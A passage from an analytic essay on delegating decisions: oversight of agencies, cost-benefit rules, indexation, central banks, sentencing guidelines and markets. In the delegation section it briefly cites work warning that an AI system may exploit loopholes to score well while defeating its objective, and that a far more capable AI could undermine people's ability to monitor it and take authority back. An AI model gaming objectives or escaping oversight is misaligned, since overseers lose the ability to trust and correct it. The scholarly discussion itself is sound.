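*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* challenges this result. In its model, the veto is better if it stops the agent from proposing poor projects that he would carry out under delegation, and such projects are common enough. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) cites a proof by Mylovanov that a veto can work as well as the best form of delegation if the principal chooses the fallback, meaning what happens after a rejection. In the benefits office, a veto that sends a rejected recommendation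 to a second caseworker is a very different safeguard from one that leaves the household with nothing.

### Patrols and alarms

A principal can also check on an agent after delegating. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that critics who had long accused Congress of neglecting this job were looking for only one kind of oversight. They were looking for "police patrols", in which Congress searches for trouble itself, for example by holding hearings and examining a sample of an agency's decisions. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions, object to them and seek help from courts or legislators. Fire alarms take less work from Congress, and its members can take credit for helping the people who complain. Congress may therefore have some control over agencies even when it seems inactive.

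Later research supports the view that Congress does not simply abdicate, though it also finds plenty of active monitoring. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources watching agencies and often respond to alarms in ways that make them look good to interest groups and constituents. Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

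But frequent oversight is not necessarily effective. Hall and Miler (2008) stress that individual legislators still have to decide to intervene. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), some scholars assumed that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, while others assumed that oversight would prevent this.

Alarms also miss some kinds of error. A council that relies on complaints could go years without learning that its program overpays some households, because those households have no reason to complain. Households wrongly refused benefits do have a reason, but the council may not hear from them either if, as Farrell and Fourcade fear, they don't know that a program scored them.

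### What legislation shows

Researchers cannot measure b directly, so they usually estimate it from party control. If the president and the majority in Congress belong to different parties, the agencies under the president probably want policies further from those Congress wants. By the Ally Principle, Congress should then give them less discretion.

Epstein and O'Halloran test this in their 1999 book *Delegating Powers*. Lavertu (2013), who reuses their data, describes it as covering 247 significant federal laws passed from 1947 to 1992 and measuring the share of each law's provisions that delegate policymaking to the executive. A law scores 0.3 if 30 of its 100 provisions do so. To measure discretion, Epstein and O'Halloran also account for restrictions such as deadlines and reporting duties.

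The results broadly fit the theory. According to Wikisum's *Epstein and O'Halloran*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, the main finding is that Congress delegates more to executive agencies when one party controls both branches, and more to independent agencies and commissions when control is divided. Independent bodies are harder for the president to direct, so a hostile Congress may prefer them.

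In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used the length of laws to measure how tightly legislators controlled officials, reasoning that legislators who want control have to spell out what officials must do. They compared laws on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, across US states, and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. They found that legislators wrote more detailed laws when they had reason to distrust the officials who would carry them out, but only if they also had the capacity to write such laws. In the US states, political conflict led to longer laws mainly where the legislature was professional enough to draft them.

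Later work suggests that legislative capacity also affects delegation. LegBranch's *To delegate or not to delegate* reports that congressional committees with more staff per member are less likely to add language that gives the executive discretion, and more likely to add specific instructions. This fits the saved-effort motive, since staff make it easier for Congress to do the work itself. Studies of committee drafting provide less consistent evidence on divided government. However, a study of the text of state laws, summarised by PoliSciData, finds that legislatures delegate more to governors under unified government and give more specific instructions to agencies that are more independent.

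All of these measures are crude. Counting provisions gives the same weight to a clause about office equipment as to one about air pollution, and a long law can still grant sweeping powers. Lavertu calls the Epstein and O'Halloran measure imperfect but the best available for Congress. Bolton and Thrower say the difficulty of measuring discretion has held back tests of the theory. Congress may also pass laws on different subjects when control is divided, which could explain some of the difference.

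Laws can be detailed for other reasons too. Farhang (2021) finds that Congress writes regulatory laws in greater detail when it relies on lawsuits and courts to enforce them. The studies reasonably support the direction of the theory's predictions, but they do not measure b or show that anyone stops delegating when b reaches 0.289.

### Where the model breaks down

The council in the worked example knows the caseworker's bias exactly. Suppose instead that the bias, b, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average bias is still 0.2, but the expected loss from full delegation doubles to 0.080 (the average of 0 and 0.16), which is barely better than keeping the decision. A cap of 0.8 now cuts the loss to about 0.045, so limits become more valuable when the principal does not know what the agent wants.

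In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that it is unrealistic to assume an AI system's bias is known. They prove that it is rational to trust an agent regardless of the decision only if its values are nearly the same as the principal's and the principal would defer to its beliefs. For a particular kind of decision, delegation can make sense even if the agent's values are quite different, as long as it is accurate enough. People already delegate in this way when they use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

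The principal may also know little about the cases that will come up, perhaps only their average. Jia shows that it can then protect itself better against the worst case by announcing a distribution and drawing a cap from it at random than by fixing a cap. Jia admits that governments rarely set legal limits by lottery. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) allows the bias to vary from case to case and finds that the best arrangement can be a default action plus a separate range of choices with random limits. It is hard to imagine a benefits office working this way, but the results show how much the simple cap depends on what the principal knows.

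A cap is useful only if the principal can enforce it. The council can easily see a payment of €900, but a generous caseworker might evade the cap by making two payments of €450 or recording an extra child. It is even harder to check whether she gave each applicant a fair hearing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an AI system may exploit loopholes in its stated objective and score well while defeating the objective's purpose. They recommend stricter controls for tasks whose results are hard to verify or undo.

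A principal may tolerate an agent it would never have chosen if taking authority back would involve a large enough loss. Aghion and Tirole call an arrangement "contingent delegation" if the principal can overrule the agent later, but only at a large loss. In the worked model, suppose that ending full delegation adds 0.05 to the council's losses. The council will then keep delegating to the caseworker until b² exceeds 0.083 + 0.05, or b exceeds about 0.365. It would have refused to delegate to her initially if b were above 0.289, so her bias can grow about a quarter past that limit before the council acts.

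*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes making the transfer of authority adjustable. The final decision is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independent procedure that the organisation has already validated. The organisation can raise or lower the AI's weight as evidence comes in, or set it to zero to take the authority back. In Dixon's simulations this worked best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, but a simpler method did better when the AI was persistently poor. The scheme requires the organisation to keep the independent procedure running, which the benefits office stopped doing when it let its experienced caseworkers retire without replacing them.

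The agent may also shape the options. Suppose the right allowance is €300, but an adviser wants the council to pay €500. The adviser presents options of €500, €700 and €900, each with sensible reasons. A thrifty council picks €500 and believes it has restrained its adviser. This reverses the roles in Holmström's model, where the principal sets the options and the agent chooses among them.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's and Dessein's ideas to companies that use commercial AI models for advice. The supplier uses alignment training to make the model follow values such as safety and honesty. The company then writes its own instructions, and employees ask questions. Park argues that the company can shift the recommendations only within a range the supplier has set, and calls this "stacked delegation" because the company delegates to a system whose limits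 another party controls.

To test this, Park gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 20 scenarios with two options each, then added pressures such as a crisis or competition to see whether their recommendations changed. Meta's Llama model was much less able to change its recommendation after alignment training. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Park also asked the models to rank the interests of different groups, and found that alignment training had changed their priorities without making them neutral.

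The comparison of Llama before and after training is the strongest evidence here, because the training is what changed. Park could not make that comparison for the commercial models. Some rigidity can also be useful, since an adviser that gives way whenever a manager mentions competitive pressure would be easier to push into dangerous advice, though Park acknowledges that tighter safety limits leave less room for legitimate changes. The company still does not choose where those limits lie. It can write better instructions or change supplier, but its managers remain responsible for decisions based on priorities the supplier may not have disclosed.

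### The household's place in the model

The household has no preferences in this model. It appears only through t, the payment the council considers right. If the council is stingy, a program that carries out its wishes perfectly has zero loss, no matter how cold the household's flat is.

One answer is that the council works for the voters, so its aims ultimately come from them. But each step from voters to council to office to program can add its own bias, and the roofer has only one vote. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Rost also argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures and voters can monitor them, judge their performance and take the authority back. An AI system far more capable than the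 people overseeing it would undermine all three.

The standard model can therefore explain why a council adopts a program without explaining whether applicants will accept it. As Weber noted, people may comply without believing that a rule is legitimate, and the council's loss is the same whether or not they do believe it. The public's reaction matters more directly when politicians delegate to avoid blame, since they gain nothing if voters still blame them for the decision.

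## Governments that bound themselves to formulas, numbers and independent agencies

Governments have usually handed decisions over piece by piece, while agencies, legislators, courts and companies fought about the terms. The models of delegation simplify this to one principal making one choice. Historians can use archives to trace these fights in ways that surveys and experiments don't allow. They can work out whether an agency already had power before a law granted it, what reasons people gave at the time, and what each side gained from the bargain.

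Historians can seldom say how typical a case is. They depend on records, and disputes leave more of them than uncontested arrangements do, so histories of delegation probably overrepresent conflict. Much of the best work also covers only the United States.

### Engineers who had to show their working

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that officials often adopt strict rules of calculation as a concession, because their position is weak and outsiders do not trust their expert judgment. He describes this kind of objectivity, in a summary of his work on UCLA's page *Theodore Porter*, as using rules to "confine and tame the personal and subjective".

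His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority, so it had little reason to standardise its methods. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* dates the change to about 1940, when utility companies and railroads began to attack the figures. Public dams could compete with the utilities to supply electricity, and better waterways took freight from the railroads. The Corps could not expect these opponents to trust its engineers, so it adopted more regular methods of adding up costs and benefits, partly to show the public that it chose projects fairly. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, Porter (2007) writes that economists came to the subject later.

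A project qualified if the ratio of its benefits to its costs was above 1.0. Suppose a hypothetical dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. Money in the future is worth less than money today, so the engineers discount the later benefits. At 3% a year, the benefits are worth about $12.9 million today, and the dam passes with a ratio of 1.29. At 5%, they are worth about $9.1 million, and it fails. If somebody adds $50,000 a year for boating and fishing, the ratio at 5% rises to just over 1.0.

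The arithmetic is strict, but people have to choose what goes into it. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) notes that people fought over how to quantify benefits and classify costs, and that the assessments shifted with the politics. The Corps had to look scientifically impartial while respecting what Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* calls the "folkways" of Congress. Its engineers lost the freedom to simply declare a dam worthwhile and never regained it, but they kept considerable freedom over what to count. In 1981 President Reagan extended the method by ordering federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations.

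Victorian actuaries, who calculated premiums and reserves for life insurance companies, were in a stronger position. Porter called his chapter on them "Experts against Objectivity", and most of it is about their resistance, although Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number* presents the actuaries in his book as people who made their name by pursuing objectivity. In 1853, actuaries told a parliamentary committee looking into insurance companies that no fixed formula could replace an experienced man's judgment of whether a company was sound. They had enough standing to refuse a formula, and an 1870 law that made the companies publish their accounts left the methods of valuation to the actuaries.

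The contrast fits Porter's argument that experts give up their discretion for rules only when their position is insecure. But the comparison is loose, since one case is a private British profession and the other an American government agency almost a century later. The Corps also had many more projects to rank once Congress began spending heavily on flood control in 1936, so it might have wanted standard methods even if everyone had trusted it.

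### Agencies that won power for themselves

More than thirty years before the Corps's figures came under attack, officials elsewhere in the US government were gaining discretion. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter begins *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) with Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture. In 1905 Pinchot persuaded Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior to his own department. Two years earlier Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House and arguably the most powerful politician in the country, had denounced Pinchot's bureau as a "cheat and a fraud". But by 1905 Pinchot had the support of women's clubs, the Audubon Society, ranchers' organisations, the National Board of Trade and much of the press.

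Once Pinchot controlled the forests, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that nobody had contemplated in the 1905 act. Cannon's allies complained that a forester was making law. Another politician objected to Pinchot's publicity operation, which sent out more than 9 million circulars a year. He said that Congress was supposed to find out what people wanted and then legislate, and that Pinchot had reversed the order.

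Harvey Wiley, the department's chief chemist, did something similar with food. He campaigned for twenty years for a national law against impure food and drugs, which Congress voted down more than once. In 1906, with more than a hundred organisations supporting him, Congress passed an act that he and his colleagues had written. The same organisations defended the department's work when opponents later tried to restrict it.

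Carpenter calls this autonomy, meaning that officials do what they want and politicians go along with it despite preferring something else. He thinks an agency gains autonomy if people believe it can do something no other body can, and if its supporters are too varied to belong to one party or interest. The Post Office did so without much science, through its reputation for efficiency and for protecting families from pornography and gambling. When President Theodore Roosevelt and his party tried to turn its moral policing against their opponents, postal officials refused.

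Pinchot and Wiley helped decide how much freedom they got by making it politically harder for politicians to refuse them. In the standard model of delegation, the principal makes that decision. Other agencies had formal authority, but it was not enough to secure them such freedom. The Interior Department ran the forests until 1905, paid out billions of dollars in Civil War pensions and, from 1902, had more than $100 million for irrigating dry land. It squandered the irrigation money, and within about a decade Congress had put every project under outside review and tight budget control. The Interstate Commerce Commission, an independent body that regulated the railways, was so poorly organised that it asked Congress every year from 1926 to 1928 to relieve it of planning railway mergers.

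Congress also reversed some of Pinchot's gains. In 1907 it barred the president from creating new forest reserves in six western states. President Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910, but the Forest Service kept the forests it had.

The political scientist Samuel Kernell disputes Carpenter's reading. According to Wikisum's *Rural service delivery as a critical test of alternative models*, a set of notes on his 2001 article, Kernell argues that Carpenter's own account of rural mail delivery fits a Post Office that was acting as Congress's agent. Members of Congress had voters who wanted their mail delivered, so a department that pushed for rural delivery may only have been doing what Congress wanted. The forest fees are harder to explain this way, but even there Carpenter's case rests partly on the anger of Cannon and his allies, and a majority of Congress had voted for the transfer.

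Carpenter compared one failure with two successes that had little in common. Agriculture was small and scientific, while the Post Office was enormous and had few scientists, so neither size nor scientific training can explain why both succeeded. He also worked through more than 50,000 pages of original documents, which let him show that the departments' reputations came before their powers. But three departments in one period are weak evidence of how often agencies win this kind of autonomy. He left out the military and the State Department because presidents have more constitutional authority in foreign policy, and his argument may not apply there.

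### Benefits that rise with prices

Kent Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, asked why elected politicians would give up a decision that makes them popular. His subject was indexation, which means adjusting a payment or a tax threshold automatically for inflation. If prices rise by 4%, an indexed pension of $500 a month becomes $520 without a vote. By 1988, programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget had indexation provisions.

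Without indexation, Congress can raise Social Security pensions before each election and take the credit. It did so in 1972, when a 20% increase reached pensioners about a month before polling day. But the same law made future increases automatic.

Weaver's explanation is that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. Suppose inflation is 8%. A $500 monthly pension that Congress leaves alone loses about $37 of its buying power in a year, and pensioners will hold their representatives responsible. Restoring the loss takes another $40 a month, which annoys the taxpayers who fund it and doesn't make pensioners very grateful, since it only puts them back where they were. With a formula, Congress no longer has to vote on the increase. In 1972 some conservatives also wanted a formula because they feared that the parties would go on outbidding each other before every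 election.

Weaver followed debates in six areas, and the formulas fared very differently in them.

| Area | What indexation would do | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | Raise pensions with consumer prices | Adopted it in 1972, corrected the formula in 1977, delayed an increase in 1983 |
| Food stamps (help with buying food) | Raise the benefit with food prices | Adopted it in the 1970s, postponed adjustments in the early 1980s |
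| Congressional pay | Give members yearly rises in line with other federal staff | Adopted it in 1975, then often voted to refuse the rise |
| Dairy price supports | Tie the guaranteed milk price to the prices farmers pay | Loosened an old link in 1981, when the government was buying large surpluses |
| Minimum wage | Raise it with average wages | Rejected it in 1977 |
| Income tax brackets | Raise thresholds so that inflation does not push people into higher rates | Adopted it in 1981, starting in 1985 |

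Members' pay differs from the other cases because the members who voted on it also received it. The formula was meant to spare them the embarrassment of voting themselves a rise. But any member could still propose refusing it, and the others then had to choose between taking the money and avoiding the blame. Indexing the minimum wage would have left employers and unions with nothing to fight over every few years. It would have relieved legislators of a burden, but those on both sides would also have lost a political issue.

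Weaver's cases are more informative than a collection of successes would be, because they include a proposal that failed and a link that Congress later weakened. The motive is still hard to establish, since few legislators say they are avoiding blame, and a scholar who looks for that motive can find it behind a vote for or against indexation. The sociologist Greta Krippner later found a similar wish to escape blame among American officials who left the allocation of credit to markets.

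Congress gives up less control by writing an automatic adjustment formula into a law than by delegating to an agency. In *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, Kamin points out that legislators stay in charge of the formula, whereas an agency goes on making its own decisions. He recommends automatic adjustments because they are fast and predictable, while Congress is often too slow or divided to update a law as conditions change.

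Such formulas respond only to what legislators thought to measure. In Kamin's example, a formula could raise the rate of a carbon tax if people burn more fuel than expected, but it could not adjust the rate for new research on how sensitive the climate is to carbon. The 1972 Social Security formula had a more basic fault. It overcompensated future pensioners for inflation, and Congress took five years to fix it. In 1983 Congress changed the system again in a deal meant to keep it solvent for at least 75 years. By 2015 the system's trustees expected the money to run out in 2034. Congress had the power to change the law at any time in between, but Kamin thinks crowded agendas and party divisions prevented it.

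### Central banks

Governments bind themselves more tightly when they hand control of interest rates to an independent central bank. In the theory of commitment, the purpose is to stop politicians from changing their minds. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) tracks the spread of this practice through the banking laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. Romelli scored each law on 42 criteria, such as who appoints the governor, whether the government can dismiss the governor, and whether the bank may lend to the government. He averaged the scores within each of six groups of criteria, then averaged the group scores to get an index from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence).

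The average independence score barely changed between the 1950s, when it was 0.44, and the 1980s, when it was 0.46. It then rose to 0.51 in the 1990s, 0.61 in the 2000s and 0.67 in the years from 2018 to 2023. Romelli counts 279 reforms that raised a country's score and 91 that lowered it. Reform slowed after the financial crisis of 2008, when many economists questioned whether central banks should concentrate on inflation, but from 2016 there were 35 reforms that increased independence and 7 that reduced it.

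The average for the 1950s covers 51 countries and the one for the 2000s covers 155, so part of the change comes from countries that entered the data later. A single reform can also count several times when countries share a central bank. In 2010 the score of the bank that serves eight West African countries rose from 0.36 to 0.81, and largely as a result the average for low-income countries almost caught up with that for rich ones. But two older indices, which use fewer criteria, show the same rise.

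The commitment theory explains much of the timing. Rich countries had suffered from high inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, economists had explained why politicians could not credibly promise to stop it, and the laws changed soon afterwards. Other evidence suggests that countries also imitated each other and responded to outside pressure. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in central bank design* examined reforms in 154 countries between 1972 and 2017 and found that countries tended to converge on the practice of their region. Those further from their regional average were more likely to increase independence, according to *Pressures to Make Central Banks Independent*, Economic Policy's summary of the research. Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which promoted such reforms, also contributed to the changes.

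These explanations are difficult to separate. A country that scores 0.2 has more room to rise than one that scores 0.8, whatever its neighbours are doing. Governments usually turn to the IMF in a crisis, often with high inflation, so they already have reasons to want a credible central bank. A government may also copy its neighbours because foreign investors treat an independent bank as a promise. Imitation probably explains the timing of many countries' reforms better than it explains the origin of the model they copied.

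If a government passed a law mainly to please a lender, though, it may not keep to the law when rates go up. Romelli's index cannot settle this because it measures only the wording of the law. Donald Trump attacked the US Federal Reserve over four rate rises in 2018, and in 2022 European leaders questioned how fast the European Central Bank was raising rates. In August 2025 Trump, president again and wanting lower rates, tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, which no president had tried to do before. He accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies, and she said the real issue was her refusal to give in to pressure over interest rates.

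On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook keep her job while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that removing her immediately would reduce her legal protection to "little more than at-will employment" (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). He added that Trump could try again if he gave her proper notice and a chance to contest the charge.

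On the same day the Court allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, overturning a 1935 precedent. Epstein and O'Halloran had found that Congress gives more power to independent bodies when the other party holds the White House. Congress can no longer use such bodies to limit an opposing president's control, except through the central bank. The Court, rather than Congress or the agencies, changed the terms that legislators had set decades earlier.

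Pressure on the Federal Reserve continued but had little effect on interest rates. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed as chairman, said on 1 July that the bank would remain independent and try to bring down inflation (ABC News, *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, 2026). The bank raised rates in September. On 9 October Trump set up a committee of inquiry into Cook and ordered her to attend a hearing on 5 November (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*, 2026). Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026).

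The rate rise is decent evidence that appointing the chairman does not give a president control of rates, since twelve people vote on them. It is weaker evidence that the Fed's independence is secure. If Cook lost her post because of the inquiry, the president could nominate a replacement, and other governors might conclude that their own posts were at risk. This could happen without any change to the statute or to the score on Romelli's index.

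### The sentencing grid

Sentencing guidelines in the United States limited the discretion of federal judges, who had not offered to give it up. Before the guidelines took effect in November 1987, a judge could choose almost any prison term up to the legal maximum, and people who had committed similar crimes could get very different sentences. Many liberals disliked this inequality and many conservatives thought sentences were too lenient, so in 1984 they agreed on a law that set up the US Sentencing Commission to write the guidelines.

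The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* describes the guidelines as a table of 258 boxes. The judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43, based on the crime and details of what the person did, and a criminal history category from I to VI. The box where the two meet gives a range in months. Level 24 and category II, for example, give 57 to 71 months. At first, judges had to sentence within the range unless they had limited grounds for going above or below it.

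More than 200 judges ruled the sentencing guidelines unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld them in 1989. Lawrence Irving, a judge in San Diego, resigned over the sentences he had to impose. Many judges complained that they could no longer take proper account of a person's life, and that discretion had passed to prosecutors, whose choice of charges largely determined the sentencing range. Bovens and Zouridis found a similar shift in the Dutch student grants system, except that in sentencing the discretion went to one side in the case. Congress still made it harder in 2003 for judges to sentence below the range.

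Federal judges regained discretion over sentencing on 12 January 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. The guidelines had made judges increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made them advisory instead of requiring juries to find those facts. Judges still have to calculate the range and consider it, but they may choose another sentence if they give reasons. The ruling led many people to ask how sentencing would change, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Preliminary Quarterly Data Report*, and the commission has published regular figures since.

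In the early 2000s, while the guidelines were binding, about two thirds of sentences or slightly more fell within the guideline range. The share was 48.6% in 2016, fell to 41.9% in 2022 and rose to 51.5% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. It isn't safe to conclude from these figures that judges reject the formula about half the time, or that they have recently come to like it better.

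The 2025 figures cover 66,036 cases. In about 25% of them, the judge went below the range after the prosecution had requested, proposed or agreed to it, often because the defendant had helped the authorities or pleaded guilty early under a special programme. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's backing in about 19% of cases, and above it in about 5%. These last two groups are the closest thing to an override rate, and together they make up less than a quarter of cases, around half of what the headline figure suggests.

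The national figure also depends on the mix of cases. Immigration offences made up 38% of the total, and judges stayed within the range in 70% of them, compared with about 40% of all other cases and 29% of drug trafficking cases. If immigration cases become a larger share of the total, the national figure will rise even if judges sentence as they did before. This may account for some of the increase since 2022.

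Location makes an even larger difference. Judges in the Western District of Texas stayed within the range in 76.4% of cases, compared with 11.8% in the Northern District of California. Some of this difference comes from the mix of crimes and from prosecutors' decisions. In the Southern District of California, which like western Texas lies on the Mexican border, 27.4% of sentences were within the range, but another 48.1% were below it under the prosecution's programme for early guilty pleas. The commission's tables do not separate these influences from judges' views, so they cannot show how much of the old inequality has returned.

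The guidelines may strongly influence even a sentence outside the range. A judge who would have chosen 36 months without the guidelines may see a range of 57 to 71, decide that it is too harsh, and settle on 48. The commission would record this as a departure from its advice, although the guidelines had added a year to the sentence. To find out how much the guidelines still matter, a researcher would do better to look at how sentences change when the commission moves a range up or down.

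## Markets and credit scores as decision-makers

People wrote the pension formula and the sentencing guidelines, and Congress can amend both, but no single person or institution sets a market price. When a government stops rationing heating oil and lets it sell for whatever people will pay, it gives up the decision about who gets the oil, and no single agent takes that decision over. Thousands of buyers and sellers each decide what to buy or sell, and together their choices determine who goes without heat in winter.

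### What a price carries

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was the great strength of markets. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against having a central board plan the economy. Experts could give such a board scientific knowledge, but much of what matters from day to day is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship has room in its hold. These circumstances change too fast to report, and statistics leave them out because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions, but that he needs some way of finding out what everyone else needs.

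Prices give him that. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin goes up. Canneries then use less tin or switch to another material. The price of that material rises in turn, so its users cut back too. Hardly any of these buyers know what caused the first price rise. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

Danaher objects that citizens cannot follow the reasoning behind algorithmic decisions that bind them. This objection applies equally to market prices, such as the price of tin. Hayek did not see this as a loss, and quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances as people become able to do more without thinking about it.

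An old objection to markets is that they favour people with more money over people with greater need. Suppose one delivery of heating oil is left in a cold week. A roofer's family needs it to heat their flat and can pay at most €150, while a couple across town would pay €400 to keep their indoor pool warm. The couple gets the oil because they would pay more, but willingness to pay is a poor guide to need when incomes are far apart. The economist Martin Weitzman found in 1977 that prices do better than equal rations at getting a good to those who need it if needs vary a lot and incomes don't, and that rations do better in the opposite case.

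Hayek's defenders can reply that the council should give the roofer money and leave the oil market alone. A heating allowance does this, but someone then has to decide who gets it.

### Labour for sale

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi wrote that he thought markets in land, labour and money differed from markets in ordinary goods such as hats. He called land, labour and money "fictitious commodities" because nobody produces them for sale. People go hungry when demand for their labour collapses, whereas unsold hats pile up in a warehouse. He argued that governments had deliberately extended markets to all three in the nineteenth century, and that the people who suffered then pressed for protection. He called the expansion of markets and the reaction against it the "double movement".

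Polanyi's main example was England. Parishes had long supported their own poor, and in 1795 magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire decided to top up low wages according to the price of bread and family size. The New Poor Law of 1834 was supposed to end such payments to people fit for work. Anyone who wanted help would have to enter a workhouse, where life was meant to be worse than the poorest labourer's life outside. Polanyi dated England's competitive labour market from this law.

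Crowds in northern towns rioted against it, and many local officials quietly kept paying poor people in their own homes. Over the following decades Parliament passed protective laws. In 1842 it banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground in mines, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. It legalised trade unions in 1871 and introduced insurance against sickness and some unemployment in 1911. Landowners, clergymen, doctors and unions supported different parts of this programme, which Polanyi took as a sign that nobody had planned it. Weintraub (2011) explains in *Karl Polanyi on market society, economic liberalism, & Speenhamland* that Polanyi thought the countermovement also had unwelcome consequences.

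Historians have mostly disputed the first part of this story. Polanyi believed that Speenhamland had ruined rural workers, since employers could cut wages and let the parish make up the difference. The royal commission whose report led to the 1834 law had taken the same view. In 1963 the economist Mark Blaug argued that the commission had reversed cause and effect, and that parishes were responding to low wages and seasonal unemployment. Block and Somers, in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003), draw on four decades of research and conclude that the policy could not have had the effects people blamed on it. They add that the same story influenced the debate in 1996, when the US Congress ended poor families' entitlement to welfare.

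This criticism weakens Polanyi's explanation of why the market arose more than his account of what followed, but the dates are a problem for that account too. Parliament passed the first factory law with paid inspectors in 1833, a year before the New Poor Law, so the factory law can't have been a reaction to the New Poor Law. Polanyi also often wrote that "society" protected itself, which leaves out who organised and how they won. Mill workers at least knew how long their day was and that everybody else at the mill worked the same hours. Even so, winning these protections took decades, and none of the laws took labour off the market.

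### Letting the market refuse the loan

Money was the third of Polanyi's fictitious commodities. After the Depression, the US government tightly controlled who could borrow it and on what terms. Savings and loan associations lent for houses, and commercial banks lent to businesses. Regulation Q capped the interest that banks could pay on savings. In *Capitalizing on Crisis* (2011), Greta Krippner asks why this arrangement broke down. *Greta Krippner's "Capitalizing on Crisis" Describes Real Origins of Financial Deregulation* (Stoller, 2014) sets out her account step by step and credits her with reading the records of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and a huge number of congressional hearings.

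The cap had once helped regulate household borrowing. When the economy boomed and market rates rose above the cap, savers moved their money into bonds, banks had less to lend, and household borrowing slowed. When rates fell, the money returned to the banks.

Inflation from the late 1960s onwards turned these slowdowns into repeated credit crunches. Families could not get a mortgage at any price, and city governments could not borrow at a time of riots. Savers were also losing money. At 5% interest and 10% inflation, $1,000 in a savings account became $1,050 after a year, which bought only what $955 had bought before. Banks invented new instruments to get around the cap, and officials had to decide each time whether to allow them. Each decision helped determine who would go without credit and angered somebody.

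Some of the pressure on officials to stop deciding who could borrow came from consumers. The pensioners' organisation AARP, the Consumer Federation of America and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen argued that people would accept more expensive loans in exchange for a fair rate on their savings. In 1980 President Carter signed a law that phased out the cap on savings rates and overrode many limits on what lenders could charge. Foreign money, much of it Japanese, then poured in. Americans could borrow as much as they liked if they could afford the interest, so officials no longer had to turn anyone away.

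The Federal Reserve did something similar with interest rates. In October 1979 its chairman, Paul Volcker, announced that it would target a certain rate of growth in the money supply and let the market set interest rates, which rose to nearly 20%. A severe recession followed. Transcripts of the committee's meetings contain many references to the "political cover" that the money targets provided. The Fed still influenced rates, but it could attribute them to the market when people complained.

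Krippner (2010), in *The political economy of financial exuberance*, compares the turn to finance with the inflation it replaced, since both let politicians avoid choosing between groups when there was less to share. Private transcripts from the Federal Reserve are better evidence of this motive than most historians get, and much better than votes, but they don't show that Congress had the same motive in 1980.

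By 2001, finance dominated the economy, and financial firms earned more than 40% of all profits. Krippner describes this as an inadvertent result of attempts to solve other problems. Stoller finds this hard to believe. Bankers such as Walter Wriston of Citibank had worked for decades to remove the limits, and regulators had let the early evasions stand.

Abolishing the cap may also have been good policy. Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl argue that the cap caused credit crunches, which raised firms' costs and so contributed to the inflation and stagnation of the 1970s (NBER, *Banking Regulations and 1970s Stagflation*). A legislator unconcerned with blame could have voted to abolish it for that reason. Blame avoidance probably better explains how officials presented the change, and why it relieved them, than why it happened.

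Taking the decision back would have been difficult. Henderson argues in *Dream Deregulated* that policymakers first wanted only to end the cap on savings rates, but that this made it easier to argue for deregulating housing finance more widely. Lending moved to unregulated brokers and to investors who bought the loans. Civil rights laws of the 1960s and 1970s had relied on the older institutions to open up mortgages to more people, and these institutions now mattered less.

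### From the loan officer to the score

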